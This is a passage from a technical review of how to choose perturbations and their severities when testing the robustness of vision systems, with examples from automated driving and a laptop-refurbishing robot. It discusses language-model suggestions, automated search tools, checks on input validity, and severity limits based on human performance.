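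Even in this process, the models' options were limited, because they had to write each layout in a fixed format with fields for the position and size of each object. They could arrange obstacles in ways that nobody had listed, but they couldn't suggest dirt on the LiDAR because the format had no field for it. Hodge and colleagues note that the format could be extended to weather. But they varied what the robot encountered and not the quality of its sensor data, so their results are only indirect evidence about choosing perturbations.

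The experiment does show how much the model's output depends on the information people supply. When Hodge and colleagues removed the description of the room from the prompt, the model made obstacles larger than the rules allowed. Without the description of the robot, it placed obstacles on the robot's starting point. A team working on the windscreen camera should expect similar mistakes if its prompt omits the fact that the camera sits behind glass.

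Some other tools that Hodge and colleagues review start from records of failures. One builds scenarios from crash reports and diagrams of the road network. Another, SERA, looks for patterns of failure in performance logs and retrieves matching scenarios from an existing database. Using these records bases a language model's suggestions on actual failures, but any gaps in the records carry over to the suggestions.

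### Comparing language models with people

Neither DeepBench nor the framework from Hodge and colleagues has been compared with human experts. Hodge and colleagues used random generation as their baseline, and Koddenbrock and colleagues used their own rules. So these studies can't show whether a language model would name more relevant perturbations than an optics engineer, or different ones.

A stronger test could start with a system that has been in use for several years and has a detailed record of failures. The record would have to be unpublished, since a language model might otherwise have seen it in training, and the researchers would keep it hidden until the end of the test. They would give the same description of the system to several experts, working separately, and to several language models, with no menu of perturbations for either group. Other experts would then judge all the suggestions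 against the four tests of relevance, without knowing their source. Finally, the researchers would count how many of the recorded failures each group had anticipated. A generic list such as ImageNet-C's would be a useful baseline, because a method is only worth using if it can beat such a list.

Until someone runs such a test, it seems reasonable for experts to write their own lists first, so that a language model's suggestions don't steer them, and then use the model to extend those lists. Rejecting an unsuitable suggestion takes a minute or so, while a missing perturbation might go unnoticed until the system fails on the road. For the camera at the crossing, a language model would probably suggest fog, glare and smears from the wipers, which people have written about at length. It is less likely to suggest a fault in one supplier's glass that appears only in that supplier's repair records.

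Comparing two lists made separately also gives a rough estimate of how many conditions are missing from both. Suppose the experts name 30 relevant conditions and the language model names 40, with 20 on both lists. Together they name 50. The experts found 20 of the model's 40, or half. If they also found half of all the relevant conditions, there are about 60 in total, and about ten are on neither list. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the two lists are independent, which is doubtful here because language models learn from what experts write. Both will tend to name the obvious conditions and miss the obscure ones, so the true number missing is probably higher than ten.

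## Can automated search find perturbations nobody thought of?

An automated search tries large numbers of changes on the system itself and uses the results to choose what to try next, so it doesn't need an expert or language model to propose each condition first.

### How a search works

Suppose a tester wants to know where a dirty mark on the windscreen would do the most harm. She describes each mark with four numbers: two for its position, one for its width and one for its darkness. If each number can take 50 values, there are 50⁴ = 6,250,000 possible marks. A network that processes 50 frames a second would need about 35 hours to try them all on a single frame. A search tries only a small fraction of them:

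1. Draw 40 marks at random and add each one to a copy of the frame.
2. Run the network on all 40 copies.
3. Score each mark by how close it brought the network to missing the pedestrian.
4. Keep the marks with the best scores, vary them slightly to make 40 new ones, and return to step 2.

The network's confidence score makes the search more efficient than guessing. Suppose the network reports a pedestrian whenever its confidence is at least 0.5. A mark over a wall leaves the confidence at 0.93, while a mark over her feet lowers it to 0.78. The network passes both tests, but the lower score is a reason to try more marks near her feet. A wider mark there might lower the score to 0.64, and a darker one to 0.47, at which point the network would miss her.

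The score also determines what kind of failure the search finds. If it rewards only low confidence, the search will probably produce a large black mark that hides the pedestrian completely. If it also penalises wide and dark marks, the search is more likely to produce small, faint ones in awkward places.

*DeepXplore* (2017), an early tool of this kind, changes an image's brightness or adds small patches to it, as Riccio and Tonella (2022) explain in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. It favours changes that cause errors and raise neuron coverage, the number of neurons whose output exceeds a set threshold. The idea of coverage comes from ordinary software testing, where a line of code that no test has run may contain a bug. *DeepTest* (2018) brought automated testing to self-driving cars, with changes such as added weather. According to research that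 Riccio and Tonella cite, however, higher neuron coverage doesn't necessarily go with more errors, and pursuing it can produce less natural images.

### Adding cars and people to real scenes

Fog and blur don't change the objects in a scene, so the original label still applies. *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* (Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan, 2022) changes the objects and the label together. (Fuzzing means testing a program with large numbers of automatically varied inputs.) It starts from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs with every pixel labelled by hand as road, car, person and so on. Labelling one image this way takes over 90 minutes on average, so producing new labels automatically saves a lot of work.

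To add a car, their tool cuts one out of another photograph, pastes it at the same position in the photograph being changed, and labels those pixels "car". Before pasting, it checks that the car would stand on the road and that its brightness is close to that of the area it would cover. It also compares the vanishing points of the two streets so that the car's size and angle look roughly right. The tool can add people in the same way and can repaint cars.

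Woodlief and colleagues made 50,000 images with each of these three changes and ran them through five segmentation systems, the highest-ranked on the Cityscapes leaderboard with public code and models. For each image, they measured how far the share of correctly labelled pixels fell, and treated drops of less than 1 percentage point as noise. They found 1,210 larger drops, from 884 of the 150,000 images, or about one in 170. Added cars caused 877 of the drops, added people 280 and repainting 53. In one severe case, the added car hid part of a truck, and one system, EfficientPS, labelled some of the truck as a building. EfficientPS had the second-best benchmark score of the five systems and the most drops, 477.

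Counting pixels favours failures that involve large objects. The adult at the crossing, 50 metres away, fits in a box of about 58 by 15 pixels, or 0.04% of a 1,920 by 1,080 image. If an added car made a system miss that adult completely, the score would fall by at most 0.04 points, and the tester would discard the result as noise. For the windscreen camera, the tester should score pedestrians separately.

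Some of the failures came from unrealistic images, such as those with a car pasted over a person walking a dog or a car with no shadow. The three researchers inspected every image that caused a drop of 5 points or more, and rejected it if at least one of them found it unrealistic. For EfficientPS, they rejected about half. The checks took a few seconds per image, which is manageable because so few images cause large drops.

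Based on the reported times, generating all 150,000 images would take about 19 hours, and running the five systems on them one after another would take about 13 days. The tool picks its changes at random and doesn't use the results to choose the next ones. Woodlief and colleagues leave that to future work. They also didn't compare their tool with another method, so it isn't clear how many of these failures a simpler test would have found.

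### PROBE and the laptop robot

*Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) uses the full search loop. Its tool, PROBE, tests the vision software of a robot that the Danish Technological Institute (DTI) is developing to replace laptop screens. The robot must find the screws before removing them, and a detection error could leave the job unfinished or damage the laptop.

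PROBE adds a soft-edged coloured spot on or near the labelled objects. Seven numbers describe the spot: two for its position, one for its radius, one for its softness and three for how much it changes the red, green and blue values. PROBE tries to minimise three scores:

- the detector's average confidence in its correct detections;
- the average overlap between its boxes and the correct ones;
- the size of the perturbation, which is the share of the image affected multiplied by the strength of the change relative to the maximum allowed.

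A spot that affects 2% of the image at half the maximum strength has a size of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. PROBE uses a standard algorithm, NSGA-II, to compare spots on all three scores without adding them together. The algorithm favours a spot if no other spot is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The search can therefore keep a faint spot that slightly lowers confidence as well as a stronger one that causes a miss.

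Isaku and colleagues tested three detectors that DTI had trained on increasingly varied images. For each image, PROBE ran 20,000 trials and ended with 40 spots. The researchers repeated this ten times. Random search had the same number of trials.

| Detector's training images | Spots from PROBE that caused a failure | Spots from random search that did |
|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% |
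| Screws and other objects | 23.3% | 6.4% |
| Screws, other objects and fixtures | 10.4% | 1.5% |

The failures included missed screws, wrong labels, badly placed boxes and conflicting detections of the same object. PROBE's failing spots were also smaller on average than those from random search. Since both methods had the same budget, this is good evidence that feedback helps. The budget was large, though. With 802 images, the ten repetitions add up to about 160 million detector runs, which would take 37 days at 50 images a second, or just under four days per repetition.

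PROBE looks for the worst marks, so a rate of 26.3% doesn't mean that a quarter of real marks on a laptop would confuse the robot. Isaku and colleagues chose the limits on the spots after discussions with DTI, and hoped to uncover subtle conditions such as changes in lighting or surface wear. They don't report asking anyone who handles used laptops whether the spots look realistic.

PROBE can find a harmful combination of position, size and colour that nobody would have guessed, but its seven numbers only describe spots, so it can't find problems like motion blur or a reflection across the whole laptop.

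### Reusing perturbations on the next version

Before the study, DTI's developers flipped, blurred and brightened or darkened images to add variety to the training data, an approach Isaku and colleagues call ad hoc and unsystematic. According to the study, they had no structured, automated way to assess robustness or find failures. PROBE's developers suggest running such a search whenever the software changes and adding the failures to the next round of training.

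They also suggest that teams can reuse perturbations found on one version of a model to test the next. To check this, they took 25 images that none of the detectors had trained on, searched for spots on each detector and applied those spots to the others. Each cell in this table is the share of spots that caused a failure:

| Detector used for the search | Tested on "screws only" | Tested on "other objects" | Tested on "fixtures" |
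|---|---|---|---|
| Screws only | 42.9% | 16.6% | 0.8% |
| Other objects | 29.8% | 37.3% | 2.4% |
| Fixtures | 18.4% | 8.3% | 15.2% |

A team would normally carry perturbations forward, from a detector trained on simpler images to one trained on more varied ones. In that direction, the failure rates are 16.6%, 0.8% and 2.4%. They are much higher in the other direction, which is less useful in practice. A team that tested the fixtures detector only with old spots would see a failure rate of 2.4% at most and might conclude that the problem was nearly solved, but a new search produced a rate of 15.2%. Old perturbations are still an easy way to check that a known weakness hasn't returned. Isaku and colleagues caution that passing them doesn't show that the newer model is robust.

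### Searching through named features

A coloured spot can be hard to interpret. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, search through features that have names, such as the colour of the vehicle in front. Each search starts from a requirement, for example that the car must not accelerate if there is a vehicle in its lane within 10 metres ahead. Experts then write a tree of features that shouldn't matter to the requirement. "Vehicle in front" branches into type and colour, and "colour" branches into black, green, blue and an open slot for anything unlisted. The search, called SeFaR, then works as follows:

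1. An image-editing model changes one feature, such as the vehicle in front, and tries to leave the rest of the scene alone.
2. The network under test runs on the edited images.
3. For each failure, a vision-language model compares the images before and after the edit and describes the differences.
4. SeFaR groups similar descriptions, and the most common ones become the features to vary in the next round.

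In this example, replacing the vehicle ahead caused failures, so the next rounds varied its type and colour separately. Those rounds narrowed the colours down to green, blue and teal. Teal wasn't in the experts' tree, so SeFaR can find features the experts didn't list, at least within a branch they included.

Mozumder and colleagues tested a driving network trained in a simulator, a detector of people and traffic cones for an experimental NASA rover, and a network that finds large rocks in images from Mars. They began each search with 100 images that the network handled correctly and edited each image ten times per feature. Painting the vehicle ahead green made the driving network break the requirement in 39.7% of tests, compared with 11.3% for blue. In the Mars images, dust storms caused failures in 2.4% of tests, while strong winds and sun glare caused none.

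On average, 16.3% of the tests failed, but that average excludes five of the 12 combinations of requirement and feature tree because their first round of edits caused no failures. Counting those five as zero and weighting all 12 equally would lower the average to about 9.5%.

Mozumder and colleagues also conclude that combined changes amplify a network's weaknesses, but their results show little amplification for the requirement not to steer left from the leftmost lane. Changed lighting caused failures in 29.1% of tests, changed traffic-light poles in 26.7%, and both together in 51.3%. If the two acted independently, the combined rate would be 1 − (0.709 × 0.733) = 48%. A green truck caused fewer failures (25.5%) than green vehicles in general.

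Another possible problem is that the network reacts to traces the editing model leaves when it redraws the image. A useful control would be to repaint a vehicle in its original colour and see whether the network still fails. The large gap between green and blue suggests that colour does matter, since both edits would leave such traces. Mozumder and colleagues don't compare SeFaR with a rival method or report its running time, so its efficiency is unknown.

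### When the network isn't at fault

The main objection to automated search is that it rewards any image that makes the system fail, even if the image could not occur or no longer has a correct answer. Riccio and Tonella measured part of this problem, counting an image as valid if a person who knows the subject could confidently give it one of the task's labels.

Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators, including DeepXplore, on networks that recognise handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday photographs. Every digit image was meant to show a 5 and every photograph a pizza, and they kept only images that the network classified as something else. Two people then classified each image, 220 people in all, and Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which the two disagreed about validity.

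People judged 96% of the handwritten digits valid on average. The results for house numbers were worse:

| Generator | How it changes the image | Valid | Valid images that were still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Patches and brightness | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Faint noise | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | Changes the compressed code from which a generative model draws the image | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Changes the early layers of a generative model | 81% | 46% |
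| DeepJanus | Redraws the digit from an outline and bends it | 61% | 9% |

Of Sinvad's 100 house numbers, people agreed that 67 were valid, but only about six of those were still 5s. If a generator turns a 5 into a 1 and the network answers "1", the test counts that correct answer as an error. Averaged over the five generators, only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label. The study used one class per task and only 20 photographs per generator, so the percentages could easily differ elsewhere.

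One reply is to use generative models that stay close to real data. Feature Perturbations keeps the generative model's internal values within the range seen in training, and all 20 of its photographs were valid and still showed pizzas. But fewer than half of its valid house-number images kept their label. Staying close to the training data also makes it harder to find conditions that the developers never collected.

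Another reply is to filter the images automatically. The two filters in the study learn to compress and reconstruct the training images, then reject any image they reconstruct badly. Their verdicts matched people's 78% of the time, but they accepted every altered photograph, including those people called meaningless. On handwritten digits, one of them rejected 59 valid images from DLFuzz, probably because faint noise had made the black background slightly grey. This kind of filter measures how much an image resembles the training data. If the windscreen camera's training data contained no fog, the filter might reject every foggy frame, even though the tester needs to try fog.

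SeFaR instead checks whether edited images still meet the conditions in the requirement, such as a vehicle close ahead. It uses separate classifiers for its driving and rover tests, and a vision-language model for the Mars images. By this measure, 93.4% of edited images still met the conditions. Woodlief and colleagues tried training a network on 48,000 examples to reject unrealistic images, but it learned to tell edited images from originals rather than realistic edits from unrealistic ones.

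Human checks are more reliable, but they also have limits. The two people who looked at each small, blurry house number agreed about its validity only 68 to 76% of the time, depending on the generator. Recognising an object also doesn't show that the image could occur. Riccio and Tonella point out that a digitally altered dog can look completely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal. A tester should therefore apply the same four tests of relevance to each failure found by a search as to an expert's suggestion.

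Until she has done that, the number of failures is a poor measure of how well a search works. PROBE's search on the screws-only detector found 34,880 failing spots in 331 images, or about 105 per image, and many are probably small variations on the same spot. Failures are also easy to find. Every category of perturbation in Leonhard and colleagues' driving tool exposed some. A more informative measure would be the number of distinct, relevant causes a method finds for a given amount of computing and checking.

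### Letting a tester steer

AdaVision, which Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) present in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, involves a person in every round. It searches LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images from the web, rather than altering images.

The tester types a topic, such as "stop sign", and AdaVision retrieves matching images and runs the model on them. She marks some of the results as passed, failed or off-topic. The next search combines her words with up to three of the images she marked, preferably failures, so it returns more images like them. If several of the failures show snow on the sign, she can narrow the topic to "stop sign partly covered by snow". The language model GPT-3 also suggests new topics based on the ones that have caused many failures.

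Gao and colleagues tried this with 40 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field. Each person had 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision and the same time with a version that searched by topic name alone. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. Twelve of the 40 found at least two distinct groups of failures with it, compared with one person using the simpler version. They found, for example, that Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow, and that a leading image classifier tended to report a microwave wherever there was a kitchen worktop.

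The classifier also failed on new images from AdaVision's groups. Gao and colleagues compared these groups with ones from Domino, an automatic method that clusters a model's errors on an existing test set and captions each cluster. On new images that matched the descriptions, the classifier failed 28% of the time for AdaVision's groups and 7 to 9% for Domino's. These figures exclude Domino's unusable captions, which made up a third to three-fifths of the total, depending on the version. The new images came from LAION-5B, where AdaVision's users had searched, which could have favoured AdaVision. But the classifier also failed on 23% of matching images from a Google search, so the weaknesses weren't limited to one collection.

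These results suggest that a person's judgement is worth including, at least when it takes only 20 minutes. The tester rejects irrelevant images as she goes and ends up with a description that other people can understand. She can then turn that description into a perturbation, for example by adding snow to the stop signs in her own recordings and measuring how much of a sign the snow has to cover before the detector misses the sign.

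AdaVision can only find images that are in the collection it searches. Gao and colleagues warn that LAION-5B may not suit specialised fields such as medical or satellite imaging. It probably also has few pictures taken through a smeared windscreen, since few people would post them. But AdaVision can search any large set of unlabelled images, so a manufacturer could use recordings from its own test cars.

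## How strong should each perturbation be?

A test shows very little if the fog at the crossing is so thin that the pedestrian keeps 95% of her contrast, since almost any detector will find her, or so thick that she disappears from the image, since every detector will miss her. The useful severities are somewhere in between, but most severity scales don't identify that range.

### What "severity 3" means

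ImageNet-C has five severity levels, chosen separately for each perturbation, so fog and defocus blur at severity 3 aren't necessarily equally strong, common or harmful. A detector that loses 10 points in that fog and 5 in that blur isn't necessarily worse at handling fog.

The same perturbation setting can affect different images differently. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* that the same brightening makes objects harder to see in a bright image but easier to see in a dark one.

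A physical unit solves part of this problem. Meteorologists describe fog by its visibility, which one common definition sets at the distance where an object keeps 5% of its contrast. In the fog model from earlier, where contrast falls with distance *d* as e^(−βd), a visibility of *V* metres corresponds to

$$\beta \approx \frac{3}{V}$$

The next table applies this to the pedestrian 50 metres away, assuming that her coat and the wall behind her differ by 60 of the camera's 256 brightness levels in clear air, and that the camera responds linearly to light.

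| Visibility | Contrast she keeps | Difference between coat and wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 86% | 52 levels |
| 300 m | 61% | 36 levels |
| 150 m | 37% | 22 levels |
| 100 m | 22% | 13 levels |
| 60 m | 8% | 5 levels |
| 30 m | 0.7% | less than 1 level |

At a visibility of 30 metres, the difference is smaller than the camera can record, so no detector could find her except by guessing. The table also shows why equal steps in visibility make a poor set of severities. Her contrast falls by 25 points when visibility drops from 1,000 metres to 300, and by another 15 when it drops just 50 metres, from 150 to 100.

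Visibility in metres can't be converted into blur in pixels, but a tester can compare both with real-world conditions. Weather records show how often visibility in a town falls below 100 metres, and the camera's exposure time determines how far a runner smears across the image. If the tester sets each perturbation to a level that occurs on about one day in a hundred, the two severities are comparable in a way that matters for safety.

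Results can also be reported in physical units. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) proposes measuring the greatest distance, in metres, at which a detector's confidence is consistently above a threshold, and applies this to clear days, rainy days, and rainy nights with and without street lights. An engineer can compare this distance directly with a car's stopping distance.

### Using people as the yardstick

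Another way to put different perturbations on a common scale is to measure how they affect people. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) proposed that a model should withstand any change that wouldn't alter what a person perceives. Some of its outputs should be invariant, meaning they stay the same, as the label "pedestrian" should when a little noise is added. Others should be equivariant, meaning they change along with the image, as the box around the pedestrian should when the frame shifts.

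In this position paper, an image quality metric called VSNR, rather than people, estimated whether a change was visible. For one street scene, it rated Gaussian noise as invisible up to a variance of 0.067. But at a variance of just 0.001, the object detector YOLOv4 mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car that it had missed in the original image.

The upper limit looks doubtful. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), as they usually do for this kind of setting, a variance of 0.067 typically shifts each pixel by about a quarter of the range, which most people would notice immediately. Other evidence also suggests that such metrics are imperfect substitutes for people. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) concludes that none of the metrics it tested had human-like tolerance of changes such as rotation and scaling, although it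 didn't test VSNR.

### Turning human limits into requirements

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, went on to test people directly. They first used the CV-HAZOP checklist to find perturbations that could cause a hazard. Their version had 1,470 entries, and removing those about the algorithm, the number of cameras and changes over time left 954. They counted a perturbation as safety-related if it could produce a situation described in one of the remaining entries. Defocus blur, for example, matches an entry about the camera's focus.

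Hu and colleagues then examined 50 perturbations from two software libraries, one of which was ImageNet-C's. Forty-five were safety-related, and 31 of those could vary continuously in strength. Several of the 31 matched the same checklist entry, so they kept one per entry, which left eight: contrast, brightness, defocus blur, frost, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change. The checklist ruled out only five of the 50 candidates, and the final eight, which don't include fog, represent less than 1% of its 954 entries.

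To measure strength, they defined the visual change Δv between an original image *x* and its altered version *x′*:

$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the image} \\ 1-\text{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Visual information fidelity (VIF), another image-quality metric, estimates how much of the original's visible information survives. Δv measures the loss, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

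About 2,000 people took part online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then said whether it contained a car. For each perturbation, five people judged each of 1,000 altered photographs from ImageNet, and five judged each original, for a total of 80,000 answers. Hu and colleagues sorted the altered images by Δv and used a statistical test to find the point where people's performance dropped significantly. They did this once for correct answers (the limit *t*c) and once for answers that matched those for the original image (*t*p).

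These limits lead to two kinds of requirement. For a classifier *f* and the true label *f**, correctness-preservation requires that

$$P\big(f(x')=f^*(x)\,\big|\,\Delta_v \le t_c\big) \;\ge\; P\big(f(x)=f^*(x)\big)$$

In words, the model must be at least as accurate on altered images within the human range as it is on the originals. Prediction-preservation doesn't need labels:

$$P\big(f(x')=f(x)\,\big|\,\Delta_v \le t_p\big) \;\ge\; P\big(f(x')=f(x)\,\big|\,\Delta_v \le \varepsilon\big)$$

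Here ε is a very small change, set in the human experiment so that only the 5% of images with the mildest changes fell below it. The model must keep its original answer as often across the whole human range as it does for these barely altered images. This requirement in effect limits the flip rate.

The requirements have two gaps. First, they compare a model only with itself, so an inaccurate model can pass. In Hu and colleagues' example of correctness-preservation, a model passes despite being right on only a third of the original images and a third of the altered ones. A pedestrian detector therefore also needs a minimum accuracy. Second, each requirement averages over the whole range of changes, so good results on mild changes can hide poor ones near the limit. Testing the strongest changes separately would reveal this.

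### How people and models did

The human limits varied a great deal between perturbations:

| Perturbation | Limit for correct answers | Limit for unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

A Δv of 0.6 is well within the human range for blur but beyond it for colour jitter. So Δv alone isn't a common scale for how hard an image is for people, and testers need a human limit for each perturbation. The limits also depend on the images. For small, low-resolution photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, the limit for frost was 0.61.

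ImageNet-C's preset brightness levels go beyond the range in which people can still recognize images, while its levels for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost stop short of that range's limit. A model could therefore be penalized for failing on an overexposed image that people can't recognize, yet never be tested on some of the heavier frost that people can see through.

None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The largest gap was on CIFAR-10, where 88.8% of one model's predictions stayed the same under contrast changes, compared with the required 99.1%. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed some weaknesses. For example, under JPEG compression, another model ranked second of seven for correctness but last for keeping its predictions the same.

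On ImageNet, the gaps were below 1 percentage point, and we can learn little about the models from their failures there. ResNet-50 was right on 99.5% of the originals and 99.1% of the noisy images. It could not have passed, because the uncertainty in that comparison meant it had to score about 1 point higher on the noisy images than on the originals, and a perfect score would have been only half a point higher. Larger samples or a small allowed margin would make the check fairer.

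Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 7,718 participants, 14 perturbations and 16 object categories. No model matched people over the whole range from no change to complete distortion, though a few did slightly better than people at certain levels. Different kinds of noise affected people similarly but networks differently. This suggests a tester could measure the human limit for one kind of noise and reuse it for others, but would still have to test the network on each kind.

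### Is human vision the right standard?

The public broadly accepts the risk from human drivers' limited eyesight. A perception system that misses pedestrians an ordinary driver would see is hard to defend, so human performance is a reasonable minimum. This standard also helps with the second test of relevance, because the label still holds if people can find the pedestrian in the altered image.

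But a minimum may be too low. Drivers do hit pedestrians in the dark and in fog, and a manufacturer might want its cars to do better. The experimental task was easier than driving because participants only had to decide whether a photograph contained a car, so guessing would be right about half the time if both answers were equally common. It was also harder, because a driver has longer than 200 milliseconds and sees the pedestrian move.

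Cameras and eyes also fail in different conditions. Oncoming headlights can overexpose part of an image even when a driver can still see a person beside them. An LED signal that looks steady to a driver can appear unlit in some frames because the camera captured it between flashes. In a trial like Hu and colleagues', participants see only what the camera recorded, so they would miss the person beside the headlights. Under a limit based on their performance, the system would not have to detect someone a driver would have seen. To avoid this, the manufacturer needs two comparisons. Testing people on the recorded image shows what the network can reasonably be expected to find, and testing people on their direct view of the road shows whether the camera is good enough.

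A radar or thermal camera may detect a pedestrian whom nobody could see, so testing need not stop where human eyesight fails. For a car with such sensors, testers should base the maximum severity on the conditions it will drive in.

### Different limits for different situations

A single limit for each perturbation may also be too simple. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a model that takes camera images and produces a planned path and a written explanation. They ran it on 1,996 real driving clips under each of eight perturbations: four levels of Gaussian noise (10, 30, 50 and 70), darkening, brightening and two levels of fog. They set the noise limit at the highest level where the average path error stayed within 15% of its value on clean images.

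Across all clips, the limit was 50. The table gives the results for the six kinds of situation with at least 30 clips. The allowed extra error is 15% of the clean error. The last column gives the share of paths in the two most extreme of six error groups, counting only cases where the perturbation changed the model's explanation.

| Situation | Clean error | Allowed extra error | Noise limit | Large deviations |
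|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 1.31 m | 0.20 m | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 1.75 m | 0.26 m | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 1.54 m | 0.23 m | 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 3.11 m | 0.47 m | 70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 2.47 m | 0.37 m | 70 | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 2.12 m | 0.32 m | 70 | 8.8% |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj, both at NVIDIA, conclude that a single limit of 50 is too strict for four of the six situations. In a seventh situation, nudging to the right, the limit was 30, but that result comes from only seven clips.

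The evidence for separate noise limits is weaker than the table suggests. In the recalculated overall figure for the classified clips, the average error at noise level 70 was 2.214 metres, which exceeded the budget of 2.209 metres by 5 millimetres. That small excess lowered the overall limit from 70 to 50, and a finer set of levels would probably have put it just under 70. The 15% rule also allows more extra error in situations where the model was already less accurate, which include three of the four situations with the higher limit. For stop signals, only 56% of the resampled datasets gave a limit of 70.

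The last column is more useful. The model tolerated strong noise at stop signals, but when its explanation did change, its path was about four times as likely to deviate far as in lane keeping. The authors suggest this is because stopping and going lead to very different paths. Testing such situations at more severities would make sense even if their average error looks fine. The result covers one model, and the study has no data on collisions, so it doesn't show that large deviations are dangerous.

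How severe a perturbation must be to matter also depends on the other conditions in the scene. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a NIST study, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. They ran five object detectors and required their average confidence to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, 25.55 metres on a dry road. The first 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. Another 1,056 used harsher weather and more obstacles, including trees, graffiti and altered signs.

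Fog and a low sun had the largest effects of the weather conditions. In one of the harshest scenarios, with heavy rain, fog, dusk and a tree in front of the sign, the average confidence rose above 0.75 at about 20 metres, fell again, and stayed high only within about 8 metres. A test at a single distance could have recorded the brief rise and missed the fall.

It is harder to tell how much the combinations contributed. With an ambulance partly hiding the sign in clear weather, the detectors reached the required confidence at about 13.5 metres. Adding cloud, rain, fog and darkness reduced that distance to 11 or 12 metres, so the ambulance caused most of the delay. The evidence for a combined effect is stronger with an altered sign, where average confidence at the stopping distance was about 0.40 in clear weather and 0.02 in thick fog with a low sun. These are selected examples, and Vassilev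 and colleagues don't report what share of all the scenarios failed.

Their stopping-distance formula shows why a fixed limit can mislead. At a speed of *s* km/h, with a reaction time of *r* seconds and a friction coefficient *f*, the distance in metres is

$$\frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250f}$$

At 30 mph and a reaction time of one second, this gives a stopping distance of about 26 metres on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75) and 51 metres on slippery wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25). Rain makes the sign harder to detect, and the car must also detect it from about twice as far away.

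### Varying severity continuously

Testers who don't know the right severity in advance can vary it gradually and record where each model fails. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) did this with an image generator in *CNS-Bench*. For each combination of an object and a condition, such as a particular animal in snow, they trained a small add-on to the generator. Raising *s*, a number that multiplies the add-on's effect, gradually changes the image from no snow to an animal almost covered in it.

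For a generated image *X*(*s*) of an object in class *c*, the failure point is the lowest setting at which the classifier *f* gets it wrong:

$$s_{\text{fail}} = \min\{\,s : f(X(s)) \neq c\,\}$$

The benchmark has 192,168 images covering 100 ImageNet classes and 14 conditions, six of them weather and eight of them styles such as cartoons. Dünkel and colleagues ran more than 40 classifiers on it and found that their ranking could depend on the severity of the condition. On painting-style images, ViT, a standard network, beat the others it was compared with at low severity but did worse than them at high severity. Failures in snow accumulated gradually as severity increased, while many cartoon failures occurred at a severity of around 1.5.

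In a separate weather experiment, a classifier's accuracy stayed at about 95% up to a setting of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, with the largest drop in fog. A tester who stopped at 1.5 would have concluded that fog was harmless.

Strong perturbations can also destroy the object in an image. Dünkel and colleagues built a filter to remove images where this happens. In a hand-labelled sample, it caught 88% of the bad images and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones. People who checked the filtered benchmark found that about 1% of its images no longer showed the right object.

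The slider is continuous but has no physical unit. Because each object has its own add-on, a fog setting of 2.0 might mean thicker fog for one object than for another. The other two studies don't use physical units either. Vassilev and colleagues give fog as a percentage in a simulator, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj use the values 0.3 and 0.7. A manufacturer therefore can't compare a fog limit from any of the three studies with a weather report.

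### A severity range for the crossing

The ODD for the windscreen camera allows driving in fog on town streets at up to 50 km/h but sets no minimum visibility, so the tester first has to ask the manufacturer for one. Suppose the manufacturer allows the full 50 km/h as long as visibility is at least 100 metres. Fog conventionally begins at a visibility of 1,000 metres, so the ODD then covers fog with visibility from 1,000 metres down to 100.

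Next, she needs to know how thick the fog must be before people start to miss the pedestrian. She could take recorded frames of the crossing, half of them with a pedestrian about 50 metres away, and add fog at visibilities from 1,000 metres down to 30. She would then ask people whether anyone is there. She should test a longer viewing time as well as 200 milliseconds, since drivers get more than one glimpse. Suppose people's accuracy starts to drop at a visibility of 60 metres. This figure is invented, and she would have to measure the real one with her own camera's images.

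| Visibility | In the ODD? | Can people find her? | What the test should require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100 m | Yes | Yes | Find the pedestrian as reliably as in clear air |
| 100 to 60 m | No | Yes | Recognise that the fog is too thick for full speed; record detections anyway |
| Below 60 m | No | No | Report that the view is blocked |

She might test at visibilities of 1,000, 300, 150 and 100 metres, then at 80 and 60 to see whether performance collapses just outside the ODD. If it does, a small error in estimating visibility could be dangerous, and the manufacturer should leave a wider margin.

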